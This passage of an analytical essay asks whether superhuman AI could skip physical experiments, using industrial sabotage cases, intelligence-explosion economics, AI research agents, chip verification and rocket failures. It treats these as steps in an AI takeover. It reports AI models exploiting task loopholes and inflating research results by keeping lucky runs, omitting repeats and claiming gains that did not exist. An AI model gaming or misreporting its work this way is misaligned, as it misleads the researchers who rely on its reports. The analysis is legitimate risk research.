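An attacker may be able to learn about a plant without owning a copy of it. Langner first assumed that the design of Natanz was secret, then found that Iranian television had shown control-room screens with much of the plant's layout on them. Press photographs of a presidential visit in 2008 revealed more details. Ordinary power stations and chemical plants are even easier to learn about, because each industry buys standard control equipment from a few suppliers. An engineer who knows one plant well can apply most of that knowledge to another that uses the same products.

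This is a good argument that some unknowns about a plant can be resolved without an experiment. But Natanz is a weaker example than it looks, because the first version of Stuxnet was apparently in use before the press tour. Pictures of the layout also don't show how a centrifuge behaves under abnormal strain.

Known physics can fill part of that gap. Albright and colleagues used the strength of the aluminium in the centrifuges to work out that the top speed Stuxnet called for was close to the breaking point. They could not tell whether the machines would reach that speed before each attack ended, or whether separate safety systems would protect them, because both depended on equipment they had not seen.

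Simulators have a similar limitation. An AI system could rehearse on a simulator thousands of times at little cost, and the results should carry over to real equipment under conditions where engineers have measured its behavior. But sabotage tends to push equipment outside its normal range, where simulators are least reliable.

### Stopping machinery and breaking it

Attackers need much less knowledge to stop a machine than to break it in a particular way. Engineers design industrial plants to shut down when something goes wrong, so a clumsy intrusion can easily stop one. In 2017 attackers used malware called Triton to reach the safety systems of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. In Slowik's view, they most likely wanted to cause destruction (The CyberWire, 2019). Instead they set off the safety systems, and the plant shut down.

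Slowik judged that Stuxnet basically worked, the Kyiv attack largely failed and Triton failed. Stuxnet is also the only one of the three reported to have been tested on real machines of the kind it targeted. This suggests that the testing made the difference, but three cases are too few to show that it did, and Stuxnet's makers had other advantages, including detailed intelligence about the plant.

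The attacks on Poland's energy sector on 29 December 2025 show what cruder methods can do. *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026), by Poland's computer emergency team, CERT Polska, describes attacks on at least 30 wind and solar farms, a manufacturer, and a heat and power plant serving nearly half a million people, during a period of snowstorms and low temperatures. The report compares the attacks to arson. At the wind and solar farms, the attackers disabled control equipment, often by using default passwords. Grid operators lost communication with the farms, but the farms kept generating electricity. At the heat and power plant, security software blocked a program meant to destroy data, even though intruders had been active in the network months earlier.

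The attackers did stop machinery at a smaller plant, which heats the homes of 50,000 people. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026) reports that they explored its network for about a week, then shut down a steam turbine and the water treatment system. Some of their other attempts failed, probably because they had not explored the network thoroughly enough. The staff reset the controllers and reloaded their programs from backups, and no customer lost heat or power. The staff at first blamed a contractor's mistake, and CERT Polska (2026) took more than three months to work out what had happened.

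The attacks on Polish wind and solar farms are good evidence that attackers can disrupt many sites on the same day without knowing much about the machinery. They are also evidence that such disruption may achieve little. Langner warned in 2013 that simultaneous attacks on several power stations or substations could make a whole grid fail in a cascade, but according to CERT Polska, the Polish grid would have remained stable even if all 30 farms had stopped generating. Whether a larger attack would succeed depends on how much spare capacity the grid has at that moment, which attackers would have to find out.

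It is hard to say whether the attackers got what they wanted, though they did if their aim was to show that they could get in. Even their identity is disputed. The Hacker News (2026) reports that CERT Polska blames a group linked to Russia's Federal Security Service, while the security companies ESET and Dragos suspect a different group.

Better AI could therefore speed up crude disruption before other kinds of sabotage, because most of the work takes place on computers. An AI system might reach hundreds of sites in the time a human team needs to reach 30. But in both Kyiv and Poland, people restored service quickly because the heavy machinery was intact. An attacker who wanted a longer outage without breaking anything would have to attack repeatedly. Langner thinks this is feasible, since owners may need well over a year to protect similar plants after an open attack.

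## Improving AI systems

AI developers can see far more of their model than an attacker can see of a power station. They own the code and the training data, can record every step of training, and can copy the model as often as they like. More intelligence therefore seems likely to speed up AI research early, and AI systems could supply that intelligence by helping to build better successors. If this loop kept accelerating without new computers or human researchers, it would be a *software intelligence explosion*, which could make many steps of an AI takeover happen sooner.

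The obstacle to improving AI systems is the computer time each trial takes, because researchers often have to train a model to find out how well an idea works. In principle they already have all the information they need, since the code, the data and the random numbers used in training determine how the model will turn out. But nobody knows a general way to work out the result without doing the training. The limit is computation rather than information, and thinking harder does little to reduce the computation needed, so in practice a training run is much like a laboratory experiment.

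Some of these experiments need little compute. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* describes a contest to train a small image-recognition network to 94% accuracy on one GPU as fast as possible. Claude Fable 5 beat the existing record, though it also exploited loopholes in the task. *PostTrainBench* (2026) gives an agent ten hours on one GPU to improve a small language model that has had only its basic training. *ImportAI 449* (2026) reports that the best score on it rose from 9.9% to 23.2% in about six months.

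Other experiments need far more computing time. OpenRSI, a project that builds tests for AI research agents, lists a task on basic training that uses 18,432 hours on an H100, a GPU common in data centres. That is about two years on one H100, or 18 hours on a thousand. The models in that task have at most about 2.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), which is small by current standards.

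### Gains that appear only at large scale

Researchers save money by trying ideas on small models first. This works if the small model is a faithful copy of the large one in the respect that matters. A change that saves 20% of the computation at every size will show its full value in a cheap test. But some changes save more as models grow. Suppose that a new method cuts the computation needed by a factor of

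(C / C₀)^0.2,

where C is the size of the training run and C₀ is the size of a small test run. At C = C₀ the factor is 1, so the method looks worthless. In a run 100,000 times larger, it cuts the computation tenfold. A company that tested the method only at the smallest size would throw away an excellent idea.

A few tests at different sizes would help. In this example, a run ten times larger than C₀ would already show a saving factor of about 1.6, and the researchers could extend the trend. But they would be assuming the trend continues far beyond the sizes they measured, and each extra test would take more compute than the one before.

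Evidence from language models suggests that such cases matter a great deal. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) describes experiments on a range of past innovations. Most gave small savings that did not depend on scale. Together they cut the computation needed by less than a factor of ten, which was roughly 10% of the total improvement at the scale of training used in 2023. Two advances did depend on scale:

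- Developers replaced the LSTM, an older kind of network that reads text in sequence, with the Transformer, the design behind modern language models.
- They changed the balance between the size of a model and the amount of training data, after finding that earlier models had been too large for the data they received.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) used more than 200 evaluations from 2012 to 2023 to estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months. If much of that gain came from methods that work best at large scale, it depended on companies building larger and larger models, and researchers with a fixed stock of computers could not expect the same rate to continue.

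### How fast software would have to improve

Whether a software intelligence explosion happens depends on which of two effects is stronger. Better software lets the same computers run more AI researchers, but good ideas become harder to find. Economists summarise the balance in a number r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles. If r is 1.2, doubling the effort makes the software 2.3 times as efficient, which is more than the next doubling requires, so progress accelerates. If r is 0.8, the software becomes only 1.7 times as efficient, and progress slows down.

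Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, argues that a single number does not distinguish between two separate requirements. AI systems must become more efficient at the research tasks they can already do, and they must also become able to do more of the tasks. If only efficiency improves, research has to wait for humans to do the remaining tasks. If only the range of tasks grows, the same computers must spread the same amount of AI labour over more tasks.

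Tadepalli estimates the return on each from recent data. The efficiency of AI systems on fixed tasks has been growing about 2.5-fold a year, and research staff at leading laboratories have been growing about 2.4-fold. The ratio of the two growth rates (in logarithms) is

r = 0.92 / 0.86 = 1.07,

just above the threshold of 1, with a 95% range of 0.45 to 2.52. For the range of tasks, the equivalent figure is 3.45, with a range of 0.60 to 8.22. It comes mainly from the length of tasks that AI systems can complete half the time, which has doubled every 131 days or so since 2023.

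In 49% of Tadepalli's simulations, both figures exceeded 1 and an explosion followed. Tadepalli warns against reading this as a probability, because the inputs are too uncertain. Efficiency was the weaker of the two figures in 80% of the simulations, which is a sturdier finding. Knowing efficiency's true growth rate would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than knowing everything else in the model.

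However, the model leaves out the computing power that experiments and training runs require, and a shortage of it could prevent an explosion that the model predicts. In a 2026 article, Forethought, a research group that studies the arrival of advanced AI, writes that if software would improve only half as fast without growth in training runs, r would be half as large. It accepts that this could "very plausibly" block an explosion. The same discount would reduce Tadepalli's 1.07 to about 0.5.

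### The compute bottleneck

The main argument against a software intelligence explosion is that thinking cannot replace experiments. Once a laboratory has enough researchers to make the best use of its computers, adding more achieves little. Economists have a standard formula for situations of this kind:

Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ).

Here K is computing power, L is research labour (human or AI), and Y is the pace of progress. The weight α sets how much computing power counts relative to labour. The exponent ρ sets how easily computing power and labour can replace each other, and the conclusion depends on its value.

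Take α = 0.5 and keep K fixed at 1, so that Y = 1 when L = 1. If ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks towards zero as L grows. However much labour there is, Y therefore cannot exceed

0.5^(1/ρ) = 2^(1/|ρ|).

This gives 2 when ρ = −1 and 2^2.5, or about 5.7, when ρ = −0.4. At ρ = 0 the formula becomes Y = √(K · L), which has no ceiling.

| ρ | Pace with 100 times the labour | Pace with a million times the labour | Pace with unlimited labour |
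|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 3.9 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 6.0 | 24 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 7.7 | 109 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 10 | 1,000 | no ceiling |

Small differences in ρ have little effect at first but matter much more as labour increases. For values of ρ between −0.2 and 0, a hundredfold increase in labour speeds up progress by a factor of 6 to 10, and a millionfold increase speeds it up by a factor of 24 to 1,000.

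Sceptics at Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, took their value of ρ, about −0.4, from one estimate of how well labour and machinery replace each other in American manufacturing. With that value, an unlimited supply of perfect researchers would make AI progress less than six times as fast. Even that pace would not last, because each new idea would need more experiments than the one before.

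### Davidson's replies

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Tom Davidson, responds to this argument. Davidson accepts the formula as a reasonable starting point but doubts that estimates from factories apply to AI research. Economists typically estimate ρ from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varies by a factor of about two, while an intelligence explosion would change it by many orders of magnitude. The estimates also tend to cover short periods. Over longer periods, businesses reorganise to use whatever is plentiful, and estimates of ρ are closer to zero. A workforce of fast AI systems might reorganise in this way within days.

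Factory data also measure the effect of hiring more workers, not of workers becoming more capable. Davidson cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster AI would progress if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one. Their median guess was six times, which is above the ceiling of 5.7 that ρ = −0.4 sets even for unlimited labour, so the guess and the factory estimate cannot both be right. Eight guesses are weak evidence, but nobody has shown that factory data are a better guide to AI research.

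Davidson also challenges the assumption that K stays fixed. Researchers need computing power only to run experiments, and if an algorithm becomes twice as efficient, the same computers can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. Sceptics answer that the useful experiments are those close in size to the largest models, and that these still need as much computing power as before. Davidson replies that the world has been able to run fewer and fewer such experiments over the past decade, because the largest training runs grew faster than the total supply of computing power, yet software progress did not slow.

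That history is good evidence against the most extreme version of the bottleneck, in which progress depends entirely on near-frontier experiments. It is weaker evidence against a mild bottleneck, because the number of researchers rose steeply over the same decade, which may have made up for the shortage.

The argument about experiments needing less computing power matters even if there is no ceiling. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) shows that at ρ = 0, with computing power fixed, an explosion requires r(1 − α) to exceed 1. If α = 0.5, r must be above 2. Tadepalli lists five earlier estimates of r. The four with a central figure range from 0.83, for computer chess, to 1.89, for language models, so none would be high enough. But if every gain in efficiency also multiplies the number of useful experiments, both inputs grow together and r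 only has to exceed 1.

Davidson also finds the ceilings themselves hard to believe, because an unlimited supply of superb researchers could design better experiments, stop hopeless ones early, run smaller ones, and optimise all the software involved. He considers a maximum speed-up of less than tenfold implausible and has some doubts about anything under thirtyfold. But what such researchers could achieve is the point in dispute, so his judgement should not persuade a sceptic by itself.

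His best guess for ρ is between −0.2 and 0. At those values, compute bottlenecks would barely affect the early stages of an explosion but could well stop it later. He puts the chance of a large explosion at 10 to 40%, defining it as at least a 100,000-fold increase in effective training compute within a year, without new hardware.

### Opposite answers from the same companies

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure the missing number directly. They collected figures on staff, wages and computing for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, and looked at how the companies responded as computing became cheaper relative to researchers. If the companies shifted strongly towards computing, the two inputs can probably replace each other. The result is an elasticity of substitution σ, which is related to ρ by

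ρ = 1 − 1/σ.

The first calculation gives σ = 2.58, or ρ ≈ 0.6. Labour can then easily replace computing power, and there is no ceiling on what extra labour can achieve. The second calculation counts near-frontier experiments instead of raw computing power. These experiments became more expensive because models grew faster than computing got cheaper. This calculation gives a σ statistically indistinguishable from zero, which means that ρ is very negative and extra labour achieves nothing without extra experiments.

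Both results are uncertain. The companies do not publish how much computing they devote to research, so Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was always one third of what they used for training, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. They point out that this amounts to assuming the number of near-frontier experiments never changed, which could badly distort the second result. The first result rests on somewhat better data, but if it described the companies correctly, accounting for the size of their training runs should not have changed the answer so much.

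Fourteen months later, Tadepalli still describes the estimates as ranging from perfect complements to substitutes. His own model uses σ = 0.61, or ρ ≈ −0.64, but this value describes how well AI labour on some research tasks can make up for a shortage of human labour on others, not whether thinking can replace experiments.

More statistics of this kind are unlikely to settle the question, and some of the researchers who produced them have called for direct experiments instead. A company could randomly assign different computing budgets to similar research teams and compare what they discover. If teams with a tenth of the computing power made nearly as much progress, computing power would look like a weak bottleneck. To test how much large training runs matter, researchers could also take many methods found in small runs and check how many still help in large ones. Only a few companies can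 afford this experiment, because large runs are expensive.

### Whether learning requires practice in the world

A different objection concerns data. Most skills come from practice, and an AI system that has improved itself inside a data centre will have had little practice at nursing, negotiating or running a warehouse. Arvind Narayanan makes this kind of argument about learning on the job in real organisations. A system that trains against automatic scores may also get better at scoring instead of at the work the scores are meant to measure, an example of Goodhart's law in economics. Fable 5's use of loopholes in the image-recognition contest is a small example.

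Forethought concedes in a 2026 article that current methods need far too much data to automate every job this way. Language models learn from roughly 100,000 to a million times as much text as a person processes in a lifetime. But Forethought expects an explosion to produce *sample-efficient* methods, which learn a task from few examples. It also distinguishes between a trained network and the method used to train it. AlphaZero's learning method produced networks that mastered both chess and Go, even though a network trained on chess is useless at Go. The Transformer was designed for text but also works for images, sound and robot control. A method developed on digital tasks might therefore work well on physical ones.

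With such a method, collecting the data would not take long. If 1,000 people in each occupation recorded their work for four months, an AI system would have over 300 years of experience per occupation to learn from. Forethought guesses that AI would learn to automate most work in competitive industries within a year of the explosion.

The distinction between networks and learning methods is sound, and it answers much of the objection. But even the most efficient learner would still need facts held by only one firm or warehouse, and the owners may refuse to share them. Forethought thinks most would agree at the right price, or under contracts that keep their data from competitors. The larger uncertainty is whether the explosion would produce such an efficient learning method at all. Forethought is unsure how much the sample efficiency of training has improved so far.

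Forethought discusses two ways that data shortages might also affect the intelligence explosion itself. First, current models can work with the Transformer partly because people have written millions of explanations and programs about it, and a technique that an AI system has just invented will have no such material. Second, developers improve their training data by drawing on human experts, who will have less to offer once AI systems surpass them.

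Forethought argues that both problems would slow an explosion without preventing it from accelerating, because they make every step harder by about the same proportion. Suppose one stage would have taken four months and the next one month. If each takes 50% longer, they take six months and one and a half months, so progress still speeds up. This conclusion depends heavily on the percentage increase staying the same from stage to stage. If the second stage took seven months because nobody had the right data, progress would slow.

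In a comment under the article, a reader suggests that the order of events may be wrong, and that an explosion might need human-level sample efficiency before it could begin. Good researchers have a sense of which ideas are worth pursuing, and as their field advances they must keep updating that sense from very few examples. The recent tests of AI systems as researchers give this suggestion some support, since the systems did worst on judgement.

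### AI systems as researchers

Agents do well when a program can score their work. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor et al., 2026) lists several cases in which agents beat human experts, including one where they sped up the training of a small language model. In July 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped train a smaller model, saving its researchers several weeks. But according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), no model in that family reached the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement.

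Epoch AI designed a test of whether AI systems can invent something new. A model must find a training technique as good as SDPO, which people had recently published and the model had never seen (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). In ordinary reinforcement learning, a model receives only a score for each attempt. SDPO also uses written feedback such as error messages, so the model can learn where an attempt went wrong (*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, 2026).

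GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 GPU-hours, a strong existing method to improve on, and no internet access. On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's gain. But its method made training much slower, and with equal training time the figure fell to 15%. Sol seems to have achieved even that by copying older techniques it had access to. Fable 5's technique did not improve performance at all, though its write-up claimed an improvement.

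Both models made their results look better than they were by repeating nearly identical training runs and keeping the luckiest outcomes. They did this despite noting in their own records that it would inflate the scores. Sol left the repeats out of its write-up. A research director who relied on such reports would have to check each one, which would use up some of the human time that automation was supposed to save.

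Newer models came out before Epoch AI had finished the test, and their training data probably included the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO, and it searched the supplied code for the name, so its score shows little about whether it could have invented the technique. Fable 5.1 also tried to build SDPO but gave up after several discouraging experiments. Neither matched the original, and Fable 5 fell short even when Epoch AI gave it the paper. Knowing the technique therefore helped, but the models still had trouble implementing it.

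The test is biased in favour of people, because SDPO worked well enough to publish and most ideas that human researchers try do not. A fairer comparison would give human teams the same 3,000 GPU-hours and count their failures. Epoch AI has tried only one technique so far and plans to repeat the test with others.

Kirgis and colleagues tested AI agents on open-ended questions, for which no automatic score exists. They gave the central questions of two unpublished papers to agents running Claude Opus 4.8, one question per agent, and asked researchers who had written the original papers to grade the results. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect when new data differ from the data a model was trained on. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional GPU time. The graders gave the agents' papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both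 clear rejections.

The agents did all the engineering. They ran hundreds of experiments and repaired nearly every fault in their computing environment. Most researchers surveyed beforehand had not expected this. The agents began with ideas much like those of the human authors, but dropped the ambitious ones within ten hours, after small and unconvincing tests. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. When AI reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents mostly added caveats instead of changing course.

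Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent, so in these two projects they were limited by their judgement rather than by computing power. Compute may still become a bottleneck once AI systems are good enough to use everything they are given.

Two projects are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI system had written the papers and had their own approaches to defend, but a further run with GPT-5.6 Sol and different supporting software failed in much the same ways. Unlike the models in Epoch AI's test, the agents did not inflate their results, and they gave up attractive claims when the evidence went against them. It is hard to say why, because the models and instructions differed, but one possible reason is that only Epoch AI's agents had a number to raise.

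Models have improved since, though perhaps not enough. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that six models, including those two, tried real tasks from Epoch AI's own work and none met the standard the group expects of an employee. Companies describe faster change internally. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*, Anthropic reported in June that Claude could handle the incremental work between major shifts in method, and that humans made fewer than 10% of decisions about direction.

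These accounts are compatible if most of a laboratory's daily work consists of raising well-defined scores. Kirgis and colleagues say they do not know how much of AI development consists of such work. The history of language models suggests that it produces limited gains, since the many small improvements account for about a tenth of the measured gain in efficiency. Agents with enough computing power might well have found one of the two advances that depended on scale, the better balance between model size and data, because it came from systematic measurement. The other, the Transformer, was a new design, and no agent in these tests has produced anything comparable.

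## Designing chips and rockets

When a training run gives poor results, an AI laboratory loses some computer time and can start another run the next day. Designers of chips and rockets also test their designs in computer simulations, but the test that shows whether a design works comes at the end, costs millions of dollars and can take months to repeat. Chips still have much in common with software, because many of the mistakes that ruin them are in the code.

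### Checking a chip before anyone makes it

A digital chip begins as text. Engineers write its logic in a hardware description language, which specifies what each part of the circuit does at every tick of the chip's clock, and software turns the text into a layout of transistors and wires. Wong, Patel and Kundojjala (2026), in *The EDA Primer*, describe two ways of checking the logic before manufacture:

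- In simulation, a computer runs the design on test inputs and compares the results with those of a separate reference model. Engineers define what counts as a legal input, and a program generates millions of random ones. A full round of tests on a complex chip can take thousands of hours of processor time.
- In formal verification, a program tries to prove that a stated property holds for every possible input. If the property can fail, the program produces an example.

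Other programs check that signals arrive on time and that the layout obeys the factory's rules. This checking can take up to 70% of a project's effort. The factory then makes a set of masks, the stencils for printing the circuit, and spends three to four months processing the silicon. A set of masks for an advanced chip costs tens of millions of dollars. If engineers find a serious flaw in the finished chips, they have to correct the design, and they usually have to pay for new masks and wait again, which the industry calls a respin.

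Until a chip is manufactured, working on its logic is much like working on published source code. The designers can read all of it, test it in simulation, and see at once that something is wrong if the results don't match the reference model. The finished circuit should also behave as the design specifies, provided that the timing and power are right.

### Why so few chips work first time

Siemens, which sells verification software, surveys the industry every two years with the Wilson Research Group. First-time success means a chip went into production without a respin.

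| Survey | Share reporting first-time success |
|---|---|
| Typical of the two decades before 2022 | about 30% |
| 2022 | 24% |
| 2024 | 14% |
| 2026 | 5% |

The latest figure comes from Siemens' *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), and the figures up to 2022 come from Siemens' *Part 12*. The fall is probably real but may be smaller than it looks. In the 2026 study, 320 of the participants worked on chips, so 5% is about 16 people. Many of them were designing processors and AI accelerators, which are among the hardest chips to get right. The survey's recruitment method also changed in 2024, which makes comparisons with earlier years less reliable.

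Semiconductor Engineering's *First-Time Silicon Success Plummets* reports that some large chipmakers plan for as many as four respins, so their first batch is in effect an experiment. But Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, told a conference that engineers are fired if their chip needs more than one respin (Nenni (2026), in *Re-Spins Get You Fired, Says Intel CEO Lip-Bu Tan*).

Errors in logic were the leading cause of respins in 2020, 2022 and 2024, and Siemens still calls them a major contributor in 2026. SemiWiki's *The State of IC and ASIC Functional Verification* lists the next four causes in 2022 as analog circuits, power consumption, clocking and yield (the share of manufactured chips that work). Analog circuits handle continuously varying voltages, and their behaviour depends on the exact physical properties of the finished part. *Analog surges as cause of IC respins* (Dempsey, 2020)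 reports that respondents cited analog circuit tuning in 41% of cases in 2020, almost twice the share in 2018. A respin can have several causes, so the shares total more than 100%.

Finding logic errors is mostly limited by computation, since the text that contains them is complete before manufacture. But some errors come from a misunderstanding about what the chip should do. *Part 12* names design errors as the main source of logic flaws and says that changed, wrong or incomplete specifications are a common complaint. In *Between Spark and Silicon*, Wang (2026) gives the example of the instruction "preserve throughput", which could mean one transfer at every clock tick, a certain average rate when traffic comes in bursts, or a limit on delay. An AI system that picks the wrong meaning can write a design and a test that agree with each other but are both wrong.

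Failures can also arise between parts that each passed their own checks. Siemens EDA's *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* describes products that fail under real conditions even though every block was correct and the software had started up on an emulator, a machine that imitates the unfinished chip. If the company already has the software that customers will run, it can in principle predict such a failure, and the obstacle is how long the simulation takes. If customers haven't written that software yet, the information needed to predict the failure doesn't exist.

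### The Pentium's division table

In 1994 Thomas Nicely, a mathematics professor in Virginia, discovered that Intel's Pentium processor sometimes got divisions wrong. Dividing 4,195,835 by 3,145,727 should give 1.33382, but the Pentium gave 1.33374. The chip worked out each quotient in steps, using a built-in table to choose the next digit, and five cells of the table held 0 where they should have held 2. Intel offered free replacements and set aside $475 million to cover the cost.

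By one estimate, only 1 in 9 billion random divisions came out wrong. The chance that n random tests all miss such an error is about

e^(−n / 9 billion),

so a 95% chance of catching it takes about 27 billion tests. A simulator that managed a thousand divisions a second would need ten months. The finished chip, at 60 million ticks a second and 39 ticks a division, could do them in about five hours, if another machine supplied the right answers for comparison. Here the physical chip's advantage over the simulation was its speed, since both contained the same faulty table.

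Random testing was a poor way to find this flaw, as it was for the old one in FFmpeg. The table had 2,048 cells, and a mathematical rule determined what each should contain. Anyone who compared the cells with the rule would have found the mistake before Intel made any chips. By 1996 researchers had shown that automated proof methods could catch errors of this kind, and Intel came to rely on them for arithmetic circuits.

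The Pentium doesn't fit the simple contrast between software and hardware, because Intel could have found the error by reading and calculating but had to replace physical chips to fix it.

### AI agents as chip designers

AI systems are already speeding up the part of the work done on computers. Krishna, Krishna and Chin (2026) report in *Design Conductor* that an AI agent turned a 219-word specification into the finished layout of a small processor in 12 hours. The agent could check its design automatically against a trusted simulator of how such a processor should behave. When the processor carried out instructions it should have skipped after a jump, the agent found the mismatch, traced it through the recorded signals and identified the faulty circuit. The finished design is about as fast as a cheap laptop chip from 2011. Its layout follows the rules of a 7-nanometre process that researchers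 invented for study, so no factory could make it as it stands.

In August 2026 Architect Labs announced that its AI system had designed and checked an AI accelerator in under two weeks, from a specification by two human architects. The design runs on an FPGA, a chip that users can rewire by loading new settings. An FPGA lets designers test their logic cheaply on physical hardware, but it is slower than a custom chip and can't reveal flaws in the custom chip's wiring. *AI agents design an entirely new CPU architecture from scratch, startup claims* (Downing, 2026) reports on a processor with 4.59 times the performance per watt of a simpler design, or 3.83 times on tasks that AI had not tuned. Those results also come from tests before manufacture. None of these projects shows how often chips designed by AI will work first time.

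Faster design shortens only part of a project. Wang divides the time into stages. If stage i takes a share wᵢ of the original time and becomes sᵢ times as fast, and new record-keeping adds a fraction h, the whole project becomes faster by a factor of

S = 1 / (h + Σ wᵢ / sᵢ).

In Wang's invented example, writing the design takes 15% of the time, verification 35%, layout 20%, manufacture 20% and tests of the finished chip 10%. If writing becomes four times as fast and verification twice as fast, with small gains elsewhere and h at 3%, the whole project becomes only 1.47 times as fast. Even if AI did the first three stages instantly and h were zero, manufacture and final tests would limit the project to 3.3 times its original speed.

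Some of the factory's work is computation. Wang cites a report by Nvidia, TSMC and Synopsys that they sped up certain mask calculations 40 to 60 times. But the silicon still has to go through thousands of processing steps.

But the formula holds the share of time spent on manufacture fixed, and better checking could reduce that share. Suppose a project would otherwise need three batches, each taking four months in the factory. If better checks made the first batch work, the project would save eight months and two sets of masks. More intelligence can't make the silicon process much faster, but it could let companies repeat it less often.

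### What rockets revealed in flight

Rocket engineers also simulate and test for years before a launch. SpaceX lost its first three Falcon 1 rockets before the fourth reached orbit on 28 September 2008. Its much larger Starship first flew in April 2023. The failures below revealed problems that simulation and ground testing had missed.

| Flight | What went wrong | What SpaceX had missed |
|---|---|---|
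| Falcon 1, March 2006 | A fuel leak caught fire and the engine stopped after about half a minute | Sea air at the launch site had corroded an aluminium nut |
| Falcon 1, March 2007 | Liquid oxygen sloshed in its tank and the upper stage rolled out of control | Simulations had left out a bump between the stages and the sharp correction that followed |
| Falcon 1, August 2008 | The lower stage ran into the upper one after they separated | The new engine kept pushing weakly for longer than expected after shutdown |
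| Starship, April 2023 | Several engines failed, and the exhaust dug a crater under the launch pad | Tests at about half thrust had hardly worn the concrete |
| Starship, January 2025 | Leaks and fire destroyed the upper stage | Vibration was several times stronger in flight than in ground tests |

The third Falcon failure shows that even a good test can miss a critical problem. After shutdown, leftover fuel kept burning at a pressure of about 10 pounds per square inch. That is below the sea-level air pressure of 14.7, so the thrust barely registered on the test stand. In the near-vacuum where the stages separate, it was enough to push one stage into the other. SpaceX lengthened the pause between shutdown and separation and launched again eight weeks later.

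Engineers learned from each of the three Falcon failures, among other things, which known dangers deserved attention. In hindsight, a careful thinker might have prevented all three with existing knowledge. Engineers knew that aluminium corrodes in salt air and that baffles reduce sloshing, and a longer pause before stage separation would barely have reduced the rocket's performance. Before the flights, however, these were three of many things that might go wrong, and a rocket with extra metal to guard against all of them would be too heavy to reach orbit.

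The Starship failure of January 2025 is harder to blame on a lack of thought, because engineers had measured the vibration on the ground, but it was different in flight. The failure also shows how quickly experience can go out of date. On the fourth, fifth and sixth flights, the upper stage came down under control. SpaceX then introduced a new version of the stage and lost it on each of the next three flights.

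SpaceX could succeed on a first attempt where it had relevant experience. In October 2024 the launch tower caught a returning Starship booster in its mechanical arms on the first try, after hundreds of landings by the company's smaller rockets and a rehearsal over the sea. Not all later attempts have gone as well. Xinhua's *SpaceX launches 15th Starship flight test* (2026) reports that Starship first reached orbit on its 14th flight, on 28 September 2026, but an engine shut down early and cut the mission short. On the next flight, on 13 November, SpaceX planned to catch both stages from a single flight for the first time. The spacecraft reached orbit and released 26 satellites, but the booster failed to return to the tower and came down in the Gulf of Mexico.

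A million dollars would pay for about 50,000 AI searches of OpenBSD at the price of Anthropic's. It would have bought roughly a seventh of a Falcon 1 launch, and by outside estimates it would buy about a hundredth of an early Starship. Musk had set aside enough money for three Falcon launches, so if each had cost much more, the program might have ended before a launch succeeded. These figures exaggerate the difference in how much can be learned per dollar, though, because most of the software searches found nothing important, while each flight sent back sensor readings that helped engineers work out what had gone wrong. SpaceX also designed Starship for full reuse to lower launch costs, according to CBS News' *SpaceX launches milestone Starship flight to demonstrate full reusability of orbit-class rocket* (2026). If that works, test flights will become cheaper.

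### Whether thinking can replace experiments

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote a 2025 book on the dangers of superintelligence, argue that a shortage of experiments would hold back a superhuman AI less than most people expect. In *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, they accept that even brilliant and very fast thinkers would sometimes have to wait for results, but point out that people already adapt to how hard it is to run a trial. Software engineers release products that don't quite work and fix them later, because software is easy to change. Designers of space probes can't do that, so they take great care to get the probe right, fit in as many experiments as they can, and include general-purpose instruments that people on Earth can put to new uses.

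Yudkowsky and Soares list six ways in which a better thinker could get by with fewer or faster experiments:

1. Notice that existing data already contain the answer.
2. Find a quicker test that is about as reliable.
3. Run many quick but less reliable tests in parallel.
4. Run several experiments at once and untangle the combined results.
5. Build equipment that performs the experiments faster.
6. Build something that will work whichever of the likely guesses is true, and skip the test.

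Before the Hubble telescope launched in 1990, NASA and its contractor had the information they needed to detect a flaw in its main mirror, but they misjudged that information. The mirror had the wrong shape because the device that guided the polishing had a lens 1.3 millimetres out of place. Two cruder tests at the factory had shown the error, but the staff trusted the faulty device. Astronomers discovered the flaw after launch, and astronauts had to fit corrective optics in 1993.

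Yudkowsky and Soares use Einstein as an example. Astronomers confirmed his theory of gravity with new observations in 1919, but careful readers could already tell it was right because it explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit. Their point is fair for relativity but weaker for rockets. Einstein was looking for a simple law that holds everywhere. A rocket engineer mostly knows the laws but lacks facts about particular valves, tanks and welds, and can't derive those facts from an elegant theory.

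The proposal to run many less reliable tests works only if the tests make different mistakes. Suppose each test has a random error of typical size σ, and all of them share a fixed error b. The typical error of their average is

√(b² + σ² / n).

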